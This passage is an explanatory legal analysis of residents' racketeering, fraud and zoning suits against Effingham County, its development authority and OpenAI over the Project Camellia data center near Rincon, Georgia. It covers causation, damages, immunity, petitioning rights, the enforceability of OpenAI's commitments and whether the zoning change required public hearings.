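Even if the residents prove a pattern of crimes, they must also show that it caused their own loss. The Georgia act covers "any person who is injured", which is broader than the federal act, which covers only a person injured "in his business or property". But the Georgia Court of Appeals has read the Georgia act's phrase "by reason of" to require that the loss result directly, not just eventually, from a predicate act aimed at the plaintiff.

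If house prices near Rincon did fall after the announcement, buyers would have been reacting to the prospect of a 3.2-gigawatt data center, with its noise, generators and years of construction. Few would have offered less because officials signed a nondisclosure agreement. The defendants can therefore argue that the project itself caused any loss, and that the project is legal.

Earlier disclosure might not have helped the owners either. If Herndon had announced the talks in January, buyers would have learned of the data center then, and prices could have fallen. On this view, the secrecy delayed the fall in prices, and may have spared owners who sold in the spring, before the news, because their buyers didn't know about the data center.

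The residents' best answer is that publicity could have changed the project. Commissioner Roger Burdette, who knew of the talks, kept quiet because he did not want to scare OpenAI away. That is useful evidence for the residents because it shows that an official thought openness might lose the county the deal. The changes to the site plan that commissioners won in November, once they could press OpenAI in public, also help the residents' case.

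A jury could reasonably infer from this that an open process would have produced a better design. Finding that OpenAI would have gone elsewhere is a bigger step, because the company wanted the power lines and the zoning, and residents could not have changed either quickly. But the authority owned the land and could have refused to sell it. The residents may do best to argue more modestly that early objections would have won concessions of some value to the nearest homes, because an appraiser's estimate could support that claim. They would still have to show that crimes, rather than lawful confidentiality, kept the public out.

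### What the damages could be on one house

The size of a triple-damages award depends on the amount the jury multiplies. In a hypothetical example, a house was worth $350,000 the day before the announcement and $322,000 some months later, so the owner lost $28,000, or 8 percent.

| What the jury finds | Actual damages | Triple damages |
|---|---|---|
| The defendants' crimes caused the whole fall | $28,000 | $84,000 |
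| The wider housing market caused $10,000 of the fall, and the crimes caused the rest | $18,000 | $54,000 |
| The same fall would have followed an open and lawful process | $0 | $0 |

An owner who won would also recover attorney's fees, which in a case this complicated could easily exceed the damages. But the owner must first prove some loss, because the award is three times the proven amount. That loss depends partly on what the owner could have expected before the announcement. The park already had industrial zoning and warehouses, so the price of a house beside it probably reflected some noise and truck traffic. The loss should therefore be measured against what the same house beside the park would be worth without the data center.

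For OpenAI, $84,000 is a trivial sum. The larger financial risk is that other homeowners would bring similar claims if these three won.

### The separate fraud claim

The residents could still win on fraud if they lose on racketeering, because fraud doesn't require proof of a listed crime or a pattern. In Georgia, a plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false and meant the plaintiff to act on it, and that the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. A plaintiff who proves fraud can recover ordinary damages and may also receive punitive damages, but not triple damages.

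Reliance is the hard part to prove. Someone who asked the county about data centers in April, believed the answer and bought a house near the park in May would have a strong claim if the answer was false, because they overpaid as a result of believing it. Someone who already owned a house has to point to something they would otherwise have done, such as selling it, hiring a lawyer or organizing their neighbors before the vote. Selling earlier raises the problem of the uninformed buyer again, and opposing the project earlier brings back the question of whether the opposition would have worked.

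Some of the April statements may have been misleading without being false. The residents would have to base a fraud claim over those statements on what was left unsaid, and in Georgia silence is fraud only when a person has a duty to speak. Two companies negotiating at arm's length usually have no such duty to outsiders, which helps OpenAI. Officials are in a different position because Georgia's constitution calls public officers "trustees and servants of the people". The residents could argue that a trustee who is asked a direct question should not give a technically correct but misleading answer. The argument is appealing, but a court may be reluctant to let every resident sue on the basis of a general statement of principle.

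### What the defendants have said

When the residents filed the zoning suit, a county spokesperson told Lee that the commissioners do not comment on pending litigation. In July, OpenAI presented the project as a model of early community engagement. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios that developers win approval for such projects only if they are "actually doing right by these communities". The county's and OpenAI's statements all predate the November suit, so they do not respond to its fraud and racketeering claims.

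A defendant in Georgia has 30 days after receiving the court papers to file an answer. The residents filed on Friday, 6 November, and the thirtieth day after that is a Sunday, so no answer was due before 7 December. The obstacles described below are ones defendants could raise under the law, whether or not any of them does.

### Suing a county and its officials

Sovereign immunity is the rule that a government cannot be sued without its consent. In Georgia it protects counties as well as the state, and apart from exceptions in the state constitution, only the legislature can waive it. According to the law firm Finch McCranie, the only real statutory waiver for counties covers accidents with county vehicles.

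The residents could argue that the racketeering act itself waives governments' immunity, because it lets "any aggrieved person" sue and counts governments among the enterprises it covers. Midpage's *Tricoli v. Watts et al* describes how Anthony Tricoli, a former state college president, made this argument after losing his job. The Georgia Court of Appeals rejected it in 2016. A government can be the enterprise through which other people commit crimes without being liable for those crimes itself.

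Georgia courts sometimes find that a statute waives immunity by implication. In *Roberts v. Cuthpert*, a gun-carry license case excerpted by the law firm Cook & Associates, the statute let successful applicants recover their costs from the official they had sued. The court reasoned that this provision would be meaningless if the official were immune. This is the residents' best precedent, but it fits their case poorly, because people could still use the racketeering act against private defendants if counties were immune.

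Since a 2020 amendment, the state constitution has had a broader waiver, but only for suits that ask a court to declare government action unlawful and stop it, not for damages. The waiver also strictly limits who else can be sued in the same case. In Cook & Associates' *South River Watershed Alliance v. DeKalb Cnty* (2024), opponents of a land deal near Atlanta sued both DeKalb County and a private real estate company, and the Court of Appeals held that naming the company took the suit outside the waiver. This could explain why the two September suits each named a single public body and left OpenAI out. The November suit names both public and private defendants, so it needs another way to overcome immunity.

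The development authority's immunity is less certain because it is neither the county nor a state department. Courts have ruled both ways on local authorities. Cook & Associates' *Thomas v. Henry Cnty. Water Auth* describes a water authority that shared its county's immunity, while the firm's *Sovereign Immunity* describes a housing authority that failed to show it had the state's. In the housing case, the court considered whether the body answered to local or state officials, what area it served, and whether its income and debts affected the state's finances. The Effingham authority serves one county and has about $346.5 million of its own from the land sale, so the residents can reasonably argue that it does not share the state's immunity. They would also have to show that it does not share the county's. If they succeed, the authority becomes the most important public defendant, since it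 ran the talks, signed the deal and could afford to pay.

A plaintiff must also present a claim against a county within 12 months. The court in the Henry County case explained that otherwise no claim exists. The residents sued less than four months after the announcement, so they should have had time to comply.

The residents could avoid sovereign immunity by suing officials as individuals. Suing officials in their official capacity is the same as suing the county. Federal judge Treadwell (2017) applied this rule in *King v. King et al*, dismissing state-law claims against two Washington County, Georgia, officials in their official capacity but letting the claims against them as individuals continue.

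Individual officials have a separate protection called official immunity. Under Georgia's constitution, an official who makes a judgment call is personally liable only for acting with actual malice or an actual intent to cause injury. Deciding whether to recruit a company, how to negotiate and what to tell the public are all judgment calls. Actual malice means a deliberate intention to do wrong, so carelessness or a preference for secrecy is not enough. From his explanation for keeping quiet, Burdette seems to have thought he was helping the county.

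The residents could reply, mostly correctly, that the racketeering claim already requires proof of intentional crimes, so any official they prove committed one would also lose this immunity. An official who knowingly lied to an agency would find it hard to deny intending to do wrong. Immunity is easier to overcome for plain duties that leave no room for judgment, because an official can be liable for performing those carelessly. Posting notice of a meeting may be such a duty, but failing to post it is not a predicate act.

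OpenAI and its affiliates have neither kind of immunity. If the judge removes the county and its officials, the case could go on against the companies alone.

### The right to lobby the government

OpenAI's own protection comes from the First Amendment right to petition the government. The US Supreme Court held in 1961, in a case about railroads that ran a deceptive publicity campaign against truckers, that people are not liable under antitrust law for trying to influence public officials, even for selfish reasons. Lawyers call this the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after that case and a later one, and lower courts have also applied it to racketeering claims.

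A 1991 case is closer to the facts in Effingham. A billboard company in Columbia, South Carolina, accused a rival of secretly conspiring with city officials to pass a zoning ordinance that would keep it out of the market. The Supreme Court refused to make an exception for conspiracies between officials and private companies, because almost any successful lobbying could be described as a conspiracy. OpenAI could say that it also only asked public bodies for a favorable decision, and that asking quietly is legal.

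The residents have two replies. The first is that Octans did more than petition the government. It bought land and signed a contract, and a commercial deal does not become petitioning just because the seller is a public body. Courts disagree about how far that argument goes. The second is that the right to petition does not excuse fraud or bribery. This reply works only if the residents can identify a false statement that OpenAI made or arranged for officials to make. The company's known part in the secrecy was insisting on nondisclosure agreements. According to Herndon, most companies that deal with the authority do the same.

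Georgia also has an anti-SLAPP law, which is meant to protect people from lawsuits over speech and petitioning on public issues. A defendant can use it to ask the judge to strike the claims early, and the plaintiffs must then show that they will probably win. Companies can use such laws too, although legislators usually pass them with citizens in mind.

The timing could hurt the residents, who may have to show that a crime was likely before they can see the documents that would prove it. A motion of this kind normally suspends discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The residents need discovery more than the defendants because much of the evidence is private, including the nondisclosure agreements, OpenAI's messages to officials and the testimony of people who kept few written records.

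## The case for the county, the development authority and OpenAI

The county, the development authority and OpenAI made most of their case to residents and reporters before the November suit. They defend the project and how they handled it, but say little about the law. Their explanation still matters in court, because jurors who think the secrecy was ordinary business are less likely to think it was a crime.

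### Why the talks were confidential

Brandt Herndon, the authority's chief executive, told the Effingham Herald that companies need confidentiality while they choose a site. He said development authorities in every state work this way, and that his will sign a nondisclosure agreement whenever a company requires one. On this view, a county that refused confidentiality would lose the employer to one that accepted it, and its residents would have no project to debate. The Current GA reported that county commissioner Roger Burdette made a similar argument to two constituents at the July open house. He said that OpenAI was looking at other places and that he had nothing in writing to tell people about until the last minute.

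Nondisclosure agreements are common in data center deals. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* argues for outlawing them but supports Herndon on this point, reporting that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with a data center built, approved or proposed had signed one. Officials elsewhere defend the agreements in much the same terms. Ralph Hennessy, who runs a development agency that dealt with the company Applied Digital, said in NPR's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) that the company had required them, that economic development depends on them, and that "NDAs are not illegal."

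The Atlanta Journal-Constitution explains that companies often keep projects secret to avoid driving up the price of land or disturbing a workplace they plan to leave. OpenAI was not moving an existing workplace to Rincon. Keeping residents uninformed probably did little to hold down the land price, because a public authority owned the land and its developer was negotiating directly with OpenAI. If secrecy did lower the price, the public lost money as the seller. Competition between sites is a real reason for secrecy, though the secrecy mainly protected OpenAI's bargaining position.

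Opponents reply that a common practice can still be a bad one, and that it harmed residents more here than it usually would. A project that needs rezoning becomes public at a hearing, even if officials have agreed to keep it confidential. The county says Project Camellia needed no rezoning, so residents had no such hearing. Diane Kreinbrink, who lives in Rincon, told the Effingham Herald that the open house "would have been helpful six months ago".

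A county can also allow confidentiality but end it before the decision. The AI Now Institute describes a policy in Pima County, Arizona, under which all nondisclosure agreements expire 90 days before a county public body votes, and officials must disclose every detail. Under that rule, Effingham would have had to reveal the OpenAI project by 22 April, ahead of the authority's vote on 21 July, and OpenAI would still have had almost six months of private talks.

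### OpenAI changes its policy

On 5 November, shortly before the residents sued for racketeering, OpenAI promised to stop using nondisclosure agreements with public officials. It also asked lawmakers to limit other developers' use of such agreements (Deutscher, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, 2026). The announcement came two days after midterm elections in which candidates who wanted to restrict data centers did well, including the Democrat who won Georgia's governorship. OpenAI said it had been working on the policy since August (Mullick, *OpenAI launches campaign to win public support for data centers*, 2026).

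Microsoft had already given up the agreements. Google, Amazon and Meta declined to do the same and told Ohio lawmakers they still needed the agreements, according to the property news outlet Bisnow.

The change helps the county's defense more than OpenAI's. Officials can say the company set the terms and has now admitted it could have set better ones. OpenAI can say it listened, but it can no longer easily argue that the secrecy was unavoidable.

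It is unclear how much the new policy would have changed in Effingham. OpenAI will still seek protection for "proprietary or competitively sensitive information", and a company comparing several sites could count its interest in any one of them as such information. OpenAI also promises to publish construction plans and noise projections before construction begins. Construction in Effingham is due to start in early 2027, so OpenAI could have kept that promise without publishing either until after the authority's vote.

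OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would continue expanding its data centers despite the election results, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

### Senator Warnock's criticism

US Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, is the most prominent critic of the secrecy. In August, he viewed the site with John Smith, who lives across the street from it, and met members of the Protect Effingham Alliance, a local opposition group. He called the lack of transparency in Effingham and elsewhere "unacceptable" and proposed a statewide moratorium on data center construction.

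The moratorium would have exceptions. The Office of Senator Raphael Warnock's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium* lists the conditions for letting a particular project go ahead:

- no increase in water or electricity bills because of the data center
- no "sweetheart" tax giveaways
- no nondisclosure agreements
- no air or water pollution
- no ambiguity about noise and light

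Project Camellia would fail the test on nondisclosure agreements, and its 50 percent property tax discount would probably fail the test on taxes. But a US senator cannot impose a moratorium in Georgia; the state or a local government would have to do that.

Many of the project's local critics are Republicans. Larry Holloway and Scott Gordy, the two constituents who questioned Burdette, both described themselves as Republicans. Dismissing the opposition as party politics would not answer these critics, though the project's defenders could point out that Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, has been friendlier to the industry.

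### Warehouses or a data center

County manager Tim Callanan argues that residents should be comparing the data center with more warehouses instead of an empty field. The land has been zoned industrial since 2006, and developers have already built about 6 million square feet of warehouses in the park with no county approval beyond site plan review. Callanan told the Effingham Herald that the OpenAI site would probably have held about 8 million more square feet of warehouses. It will instead hold 4 million square feet of data center.

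His estimate is plausible. If the existing warehouses stand on the park's other 1,200 acres, they average about 5,000 square feet an acre. Eight million square feet on OpenAI's 1,400 acres would average about 5,700 square feet an acre, which is only slightly denser.

Callanan often hears complaints about trucks and worn roads, and Burdette told his constituents that he would take 400 new jobs over 1,000 more trucks. Callanan worked for the government of Berkeley County, South Carolina, where Google has data centers in an industrial park. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that, apart from Google's efforts in the community, "you wouldn't even know they were there."

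The comparison is a good answer to anyone who expected the land to stay wooded, but a weaker one to the neighbors' main worries, because buildings with the same floor area can operate very differently. Warehouses don't need 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, or the cooling equipment and backup generators that go with it. The comparison also omits the pace of construction. If developers built the existing warehouses after the 2016 development deal, they took about a decade to add 6 million square feet, and another 8 million could have taken even longer. OpenAI's construction phases run from 2028 to 2034.

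OpenAI says the campus will use less water than a warehouse project on the same site, but Herndon told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would use "more than a warehouse" because it will have more employees. Both could be right if Herndon meant a single warehouse.

Burdette put the argument more bluntly at the open house. He said nobody would have complained if the county had announced a warehouse on land zoned for warehouses, and asked, "But because it's a data center, suddenly you care?" Gordy said yes, because people cared about data centers, and asked whether Burdette had been paying attention. Port Wentworth, the nearest town to Rincon, had already passed a moratorium on them.

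### Did officials ask hard questions?

Officials say they examined the project carefully on residents' behalf. In the joint press release from the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority, the county and the schools, Callanan said officials had done their own research, had visited comparable facilities and had worked with the company so that "community concerns were thoroughly addressed before moving forward". Yancy Ford, the school superintendent, said he had visited several data centers. Commissioner Jamie DeLoach said commissioners had received satisfactory answers to their questions about water, energy costs and tax revenue.

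The terms of the deal partly support this. Officials arranged the tax payments so that the schools would not lose state funding, which Herndon cites as a reason for the discount. OpenAI also agreed to give up 1 gigawatt, nearly a third of its maximum demand, when the grid is under strain. The company raised its offer of community money at the last minute, possibly because officials pushed for more, although The Current does not report the reason.

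Opponents reply that officials could not have addressed the community's concerns thoroughly without asking the community what they were. The visit to Abilene, Texas, was a company-led tour of OpenAI's campus. After months of planning, basic facts about the Georgia site were still unclear to the public. Officials had also not secured everything they could, since commissioners won further changes to the site plan in November, after months of public pressure.

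The authority prepared for the public's reaction. It hired Direct Communications, an Alabama public relations firm, under an agreement dated 17 April, three months before the announcement. The Current GA found that the firm had invoiced $77,000 by the end of July and that its duties included "issue management". Herndon said his small staff had no public relations expertise and that the firm also worked on other projects. Before the open house, the firm used Claude, a chatbot made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to produce a briefing on public opinion. The briefing told officials to expect a skeptical audience and named likely opponents.

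Hiring a public relations firm is normal for a body with a large project to announce, but it weakens any suggestion that the anger surprised officials.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's largest local promise is $80 million in community benefits "over the life of the project", separate from taxes. The company says residents will help decide how to spend the money, and suggests uses such as schools, public safety, health care, housing and small businesses.

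That is a lot for a county of 75,000 people, at more than $1,000 each. It is also about 0.4 percent of the $20 billion investment and about a tenth of the $773.6 million that OpenAI's affiliate paid for the land, according to records the Statesboro Herald described. OpenAI has not said how long "the life of the project" is, but over the 15 years of the tax discount, the money would come to about $5.3 million a year.

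The first payment was almost that much. On 1 September, OpenAI and the school district announced that the company would spend $4.8 million on free breakfasts and lunches for the district's more than 14,000 pupils for the rest of the 2026-27 school year. The meals began a week later. Kim Dennis of the United Way, a charity, told the school board that a family could save more than $1,000 per child, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals*. That would be true for a child who would otherwise have paid about $6 a day for both meals, every school day. The grant averages about $340 per pupil because many children don't eat at school every day.

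Residents challenged commissioners about the project at a rare Saturday session while others protested outside. The meal grant was announced three days later, and the zoning suit was filed the day after that. The timing invites suspicion, but OpenAI could not have been responding to the suit unless it knew one was coming. Hank Evans, who leads OpenAI's community engagement, said the idea came from weeks of meetings with residents and local groups. In WSB-TV's *OpenAI $4.8M grant provides student meals for Effingham County families* (2026), he called the meals "one immediate way we can help families now". OpenAI has funded them for only one year.

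OpenAI also offers up to $71 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool. Each eligible student at a Georgia college or technical school can claim $100 in credits for use beyond the free version's limits. The $71 million would cover 710,000 students, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes as more than enough for everyone eligible. The actual total depends on how many students sign up, and the credits cost OpenAI less than their listed value because they are for its own product. The offer is statewide, so most of the credits will go to people who live far from Rincon.

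OpenAI says a "Georgia Community Compact" will set out its commitments in detail, with ways to hold the company to them. An independent firm will check each year whether OpenAI has kept its promises and publish the results. This check is stronger than the one OpenAI plans for a similar project in Pike County, Ohio, where the company will write its own annual report.

Bill Wright, who moved to Savannah to get away from the data centers of Northern Virginia, told The Current GA at the open house, "They make promises with no guarantees."

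### Which promises anyone can enforce

Wright was correct about the community benefits, but OpenAI has also made contractual commitments. Its memorandum of understanding with the development authority covers investment, jobs, tax payments and, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the cut in power use at peak times.

| Commitment | Where OpenAI made it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
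| $4 billion and 80 jobs in each of five phases | Memorandum | The development authority |
| Average pay of $80,000 for at least 400 workers | Memorandum | The development authority |
| Payments in place of property tax for 15 years | Memorandum | The development authority |
| Giving up 1 gigawatt at peak times | Memorandum | The development authority |
| Longer earth bank and planting | Site plan approved on 17 November | The county, through its permits |
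| $4.8 million for school meals | Grant to the school district | The district, if it has a written agreement |
| The rest of the $80 million | Public announcement | Probably no one |
| Codex credits | Public announcement | Probably no one, beyond the terms students accept |
| Annual independent audit | Public announcement | Probably no one |
| Georgia Community Compact | Promised in July, still to be written then | Depends on who signs it and what it says |

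The contractual promises also have limits. The 400 workers can work for outside contractors, and OpenAI does not have to provide health insurance or pensions. If the investment and job targets are conditions for the tax discount, the authority could withdraw the discount if OpenAI misses them, but it could not force the company to build or hire.

Residents probably can't enforce the memorandum. Georgia law lets outsiders sue over a contract only if the parties made it for their benefit, and courts rarely find that a government contract gives the public that right. Residents must rely on the authority to enforce it. The authority championed the project and has approved a three-year lease of the third floor of its office building to OpenAI, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI to Lease Office Space in Rincon*.

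The authority might have some claim to the $80 million. Georgia courts can enforce an informal promise if someone reasonably relied on it and it would be unjust to let the other side back out. The authority could argue that it approved the deal partly because of OpenAI's last-minute offer. But that argument would be much harder to make if the memorandum, like many contracts, has a clause making the written document the whole agreement.

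Officials could have avoided the problem by putting the financial commitments in writing. Other local governments have signed community benefits agreements, contracts that list what a developer will provide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten data center agreements of this kind. Effingham could still ask for one, and the compact could become one if OpenAI signs it with the county or the school district.

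For now, OpenAI has good practical reasons to pay. It still needs approval for its development plan, it will be building in Effingham for years, and it wants other communities to accept its data centers. Those reasons will weaken as it finishes construction, which is when an enforceable agreement would matter most.

### How much local support the project has

At the meeting on 17 November, opponents shouted "shame, shame" as commissioners discussed data centers. Burdette, whose district includes the site, told them "It's not just you," according to Van Brimmer, and said he often heard from constituents who supported OpenAI. He also mentioned the free school meals and the prospect of lower property taxes.

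He is surely right that supporters exist. Dozens of people at the July open house asked OpenAI's staff about jobs, and residents who welcome a project have less reason to spend an evening at a commission meeting. But other people can't easily count private messages to a commissioner, and the public signs suggest opposition. More than 10,000 people signed the petition against the project, and a write-in candidate backed by opponents received almost 1,000 votes on 3 November. Neither number measures local opinion well, since people outside the county could sign the petition and the candidate's name was not on the ballot.

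## Whether the zoning change needed public hearings

Michelle Finch-Mincey, Lehman Mincey Jr. and Raymond Carver say that Effingham County changed its zoning code without following the required procedure. They filed the zoning suit in Superior Court on 2 September 2026, and it is much simpler than the racketeering case they brought two months later. They have to show that the commission had to hold a public hearing before it gave final approval to Ordinance 2026-352 on 4 August, and that it didn't.

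Based on the public record, the residents have a good chance of showing that the zoning change needed public hearings. Winning might not make a data center illegal on OpenAI's land, though, because the county says data centers were already legal there.

### What the residents claim

In their complaint, the residents say the ordinance "was not presented to the Planning Board for the required public hearing", according to the Effingham Herald, and that the commission held no hearing of its own. They say the county's zoning code requires both hearings. They also cite Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law, which requires at least one. They want the judge to void the ordinance but not to halt construction.

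They also make several side claims:

- Commissioners weakened the planning board's role in zoning changes without following the county's own rules.
- Officials held an executive session that they did not properly announce.
- Some officials may have had conflicts of interest.
- Someone gave a private corporation information about Effingham residents.
- The county violated the plaintiffs' right to due process.

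The county had not answered in court when the Effingham Herald reported the suit, and the county's spokesperson declined to comment. Lee reported that the judge would set the deadline for a response. The case was still pending when the residents filed the November suit.

Commission chairman Damon Rahn came closer to giving a defense on 4 August, before anyone had sued. In the Effingham Herald's *Project Camellia*, he challenged critics to "prove me wrong" about secret deals, and said that no elected county official had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that the county had no agreements with OpenAI. Neither statement is about hearings. The first does not cover county manager Tim Callanan, who is unelected and whom the residents accuse of signing a nondisclosure agreement.

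### What counts as a zoning decision

Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law, passed in 1985, leaves counties free to choose their zoning but regulates how they adopt it. Its main requirements apply to "zoning decisions", which are certain final legislative acts, including adopting a zoning ordinance, changing the text of one, moving a property from one zoning category to another, and granting a special use permit.

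Ordinance 2026-352 changed the text of the zoning code, so it fits the definition regardless of its subject. A change only to the rules for mulching businesses would also have needed a hearing. The county's main factual argument, that data centers were already on the list, therefore doesn't answer the claim that it skipped a required step. That argument matters only to what happens if a court invalidates the ordinance.

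### Notice and hearing

A local government must hold a hearing on a proposed zoning action and publish a notice in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days beforehand, giving the time, place and purpose, according to the rule reproduced by the legal database CounselStack. The county must also have written hearing procedures that give supporters and opponents equal minimum time to speak, at least ten minutes per side, according to Justia's *2006 Georgia Code* (2006).

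Effingham's commission takes up an ordinance at one meeting, called the first reading, and votes on it at another, called the second reading. These readings are not necessarily public hearings, because commissioners could complete both without letting the public speak. Putting an item on an agenda also doesn't count as newspaper notice.

Back issues of the Effingham Herald, which prints the county's legal notices, would show whether the county gave notice. For a hearing on 4 August, the notice had to appear between 20 June and 20 July. The Herald comes out on Wednesdays, so the notice would be in one of the four issues from 24 June to 15 July. If the hearing was on 21 July, when commissioners discussed changes to permitted uses, the notice had to appear between 6 June and 6 July. Both periods ended before OpenAI announced the project on 22 July, so even readers of a lawful notice would not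 have known that a data center was coming.

Residents knew about Project Camellia by 4 August, when they filled the commission chamber and an overflow room even though the project was not on the agenda. Rahn told them the commission had other business and would set aside another day for "nothing but the data center". At the same meeting, the commission gave final approval to the ordinance that the residents are now challenging. It may have held a hearing on the ordinance under a heading that few people in the room recognized, and the minutes should show whether it did.

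Commissioners eventually listened to residents for about three hours on Saturday 29 August. Commissioner Roger Burdette said at that session that he had been wrong not to tell the public sooner, according to the Effingham Herald. But the law requires a hearing on a *proposed* action, and the ordinance was already 25 days old.

The county was following the procedure for other zoning changes that spring. An ordinance rezoning about 21 acres on Abercorn Road records that the county published notice under the Zoning Procedures Law and held a public hearing on 12 May (Effingham County, 2026). That ordinance rezoned a single property, but *Text Amendment Zoning Ordinance* (Wright, 2026), a staff report on buildings and uses that predate current rules, is also dated 12 May. This suggests that officials took at least one change to the code's text to the same meeting. If so, the county would struggle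 to argue that it thought text changes were exempt.

### Who can sue, and by when

Since 2022, the Zoning Procedures Law has given people 30 days from a written decision to challenge it in superior court. The residents filed 29 days after the vote.

The three residents probably have the right to sue. Carver lives near the site, and all three say the change could affect their property values, health and quality of life. Georgia courts have traditionally expected neighbors to show this kind of particular harm in zoning cases. The residents may not need to show it, because the Georgia Supreme Court held in *Sons of Confederate Veterans v. Henry County* (2022) that a county's residents, taxpayers and voters can sue to make the county follow the law without showing a personal loss.

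A later case, *Cobb County v. Floam* (2024), makes this harder because the same court said that people who ask a judge to declare a local measure invalid must be uncertain about what they themselves should do next. A landowner deciding whether to build meets that requirement, but a neighbor who only objects to the building may not. The three residents can avoid this problem because they also want an order that stops the county from using the ordinance.

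### What happens if the county skipped the hearing

Georgia courts enforce the notice rule strictly. In *Hoechstetter v. Pickens County* (2017), reproduced by CounselStack, the state Court of Appeals wrote that failing to follow the rule makes a zoning decision invalid. The residents therefore don't have to show that a hearing would have changed any votes. This is a large advantage over the November suit, where they must link the secrecy to a financial loss.

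The neighbors challenging a land use permit in *Hoechstetter* lost in the Court of Appeals but won in the Georgia Supreme Court in 2018. Kirk and Ajanaku explain in *Georgia Supreme Court Hoechstetter v. Pickens County Decision Poses Zoning Process Challenges* that lawyers had long debated whether a single hearing before an advisory body, such as a planning commission, was enough. The ruling made it riskier for a county to rely on that hearing alone. The Effingham residents say that neither the planning board nor the county's governing body held a hearing, so the issue would come up only if the county produced evidence that the planning board alone had held one.

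The residents' claim about the planning board is weaker than their claim about the commission. State law requires two hearings only for certain changes that would open single-family neighborhoods to denser housing. For an industrial use, only the county's own code could require a second hearing, and the commission had been revising that code.

Melser's (2026) staff report for the commission's 17 March meeting, *Amendment to I-1, L-1, and H-1*, proposed the "removal of outdated procedural processes to remove references to Planning Board" from the industrial zoning sections. The clean draft, Effingham County's *Amendment to Part II, Appendix C, Article V*, would let the commission approve conditional uses on older industrial land without the planning board's review. If the commission adopted it, the planning board lost that role while OpenAI was negotiating with the development authority.

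The draft covered only the industrial sections of the zoning code, so it could have left in place any general rule requiring a planning board hearing before the county amends the code. The residents could also argue that a measure removing the planning board's role needed a hearing itself, and that the board kept its role if nobody held one. The claim that the county weakened the planning board is therefore the most useful of the side claims, since it could restore a hearing requirement that the county may say it repealed.

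Board members Neal Kessler and Lyndsay Smith resigned during the summer. They had raised concerns about communication and about what board members knew of the project, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Planning Board Resignations Raise Data Center Questions* (2026). Both could testify about whether this ordinance ever came before the board, though their resignations don't prove that the county bypassed it.

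### The other side claims

The remaining claims probably add little to the case. Georgia's law on conflicts of interest in zoning requires officials to disclose a financial interest in a property and stay out of the decision. But it covers rezonings, which move land from one category to another, and may not cover a change to the list of uses. The Effingham Herald's account doesn't identify an official or a financial interest. Passing residents' information to a company could be improper, but it has no obvious connection to whether the commission held a hearing. The executive session falls under the open-meetings law.

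On due process, the county can cite the US Supreme Court's 1915 decision in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*. The court held that when government makes a general rule affecting many people, the Constitution doesn't entitle each of them to a hearing. The residents could reply that a rule for all industrial land was really a rule for one site, noting that commissioners knew of no other data center projects. But they would have to show that the ordinance made a difference for that site, which is the main factual dispute in the case.

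### Were data centers already allowed?

Callanan says the county didn't have to change its zoning for OpenAI, but the residents say Ordinance 2026-352 "paved the way". News reports of the suit also conflict on this point. The Effingham Herald gives the residents' version most plainly in a photo caption, which says the ordinance allowed data centers in areas where the county had not previously permitted them.

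Evidence from before the lawsuit gives the county's account decent support. On 23 July, Burdette told two constituents that the industrial zoning already included data centers and that commissioners had nothing to vote on, The Current GA reported. On 4 August, Callanan said that the county's only action on Project Camellia since the announcement was issuing a zoning verification letter, a routine document confirming that a proposed use meets the zoning rules. If the letter covered a data center, county staff had concluded that it was legal before the ordinance took effect. A staff letter can't make a use lawful, but this one makes it less likely that the county invented its argument for the lawsuit.

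Staff reports from 2025 and 2026 show a more complicated history than either side has described. The county lists permitted uses in a long table, and it repeatedly revised the table or the rules that refer to it.

In *2nd Reading Ordinance*, Fernald (2025) asked commissioners to approve the table on 15 July 2025 and said that a steering committee had been reviewing the zoning code since December 2024. The July date is hard to reconcile with the Effingham Herald's earlier dates for the table, unless the July version replaced an existing one. Even if the table became law only in July, that was three months before OpenAI first met the development authority.

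The next revision came after that meeting. *2nd Reading* (Fernald, 2025), a report for 16 December 2025, listed corrections, including the addition of an older category, I-1, to the table. The county no longer assigns I-1 to new land, but some parcels still have it. Fernald proposed giving I-1 every use allowed on heavy industrial land. Most of the other corrections were routine, such as separating cremation services from cemeteries. However, one made natural gas power plants a permitted use in industrial districts.

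| Date | What the commission had before it | What it meant for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| January and April 2025 | The first table and its extension, according to the Effingham Herald | Permitted on light industrial land, then on heavy |
| 15 July 2025 | Second reading of the table, according to Fernald | Not stated in the staff report |
| 16 December 2025 | Corrections to the table, according to Fernald | I-1 land would get all heavy industrial uses |
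| 17 March 2026 | New industrial sections, according to Melser | The table would replace the separate list of uses for I-1 land |
| 4 August 2026 | Final approval of Ordinance 2026-352 | Disputed |

If OpenAI's site was zoned I-1, the December correction may have added data centers to the site's list of uses, almost seven weeks after the company met the authority. The site could well have been I-1. The county zoned it industrial in 2006, and the old I-1 section covered both light and heavy industrial uses, which would fit reports that the site has both kinds of zoning. An official zoning map from late 2025 would show whether it was I-1.

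The residents would then have a stronger argument than the one reporters have described. The county manager's office reviewed both the December and the March changes, and Callanan has said he joined the talks with OpenAI in January. But the staff gave an ordinary reason for each change, and no record released so far connects either one to OpenAI. Planning departments routinely make corrections such as adding a forgotten category to a table.

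### Would a data center have fitted anyway?

Callanan also argued to the Effingham Herald that the county would probably have treated a data center as a heavy industrial use even before the table named data centers, because "that's where it would have gone if that request had come in."

The old I-1 section partly supports him. The marked-up March draft shows the wording staff wanted to delete, including a sentence allowing all commercial uses in the industrial district. A data center run for profit is arguably a commercial use. The old lists also included warehousing, offices, research facilities, utility operations centers and energy plants, but not data centers.

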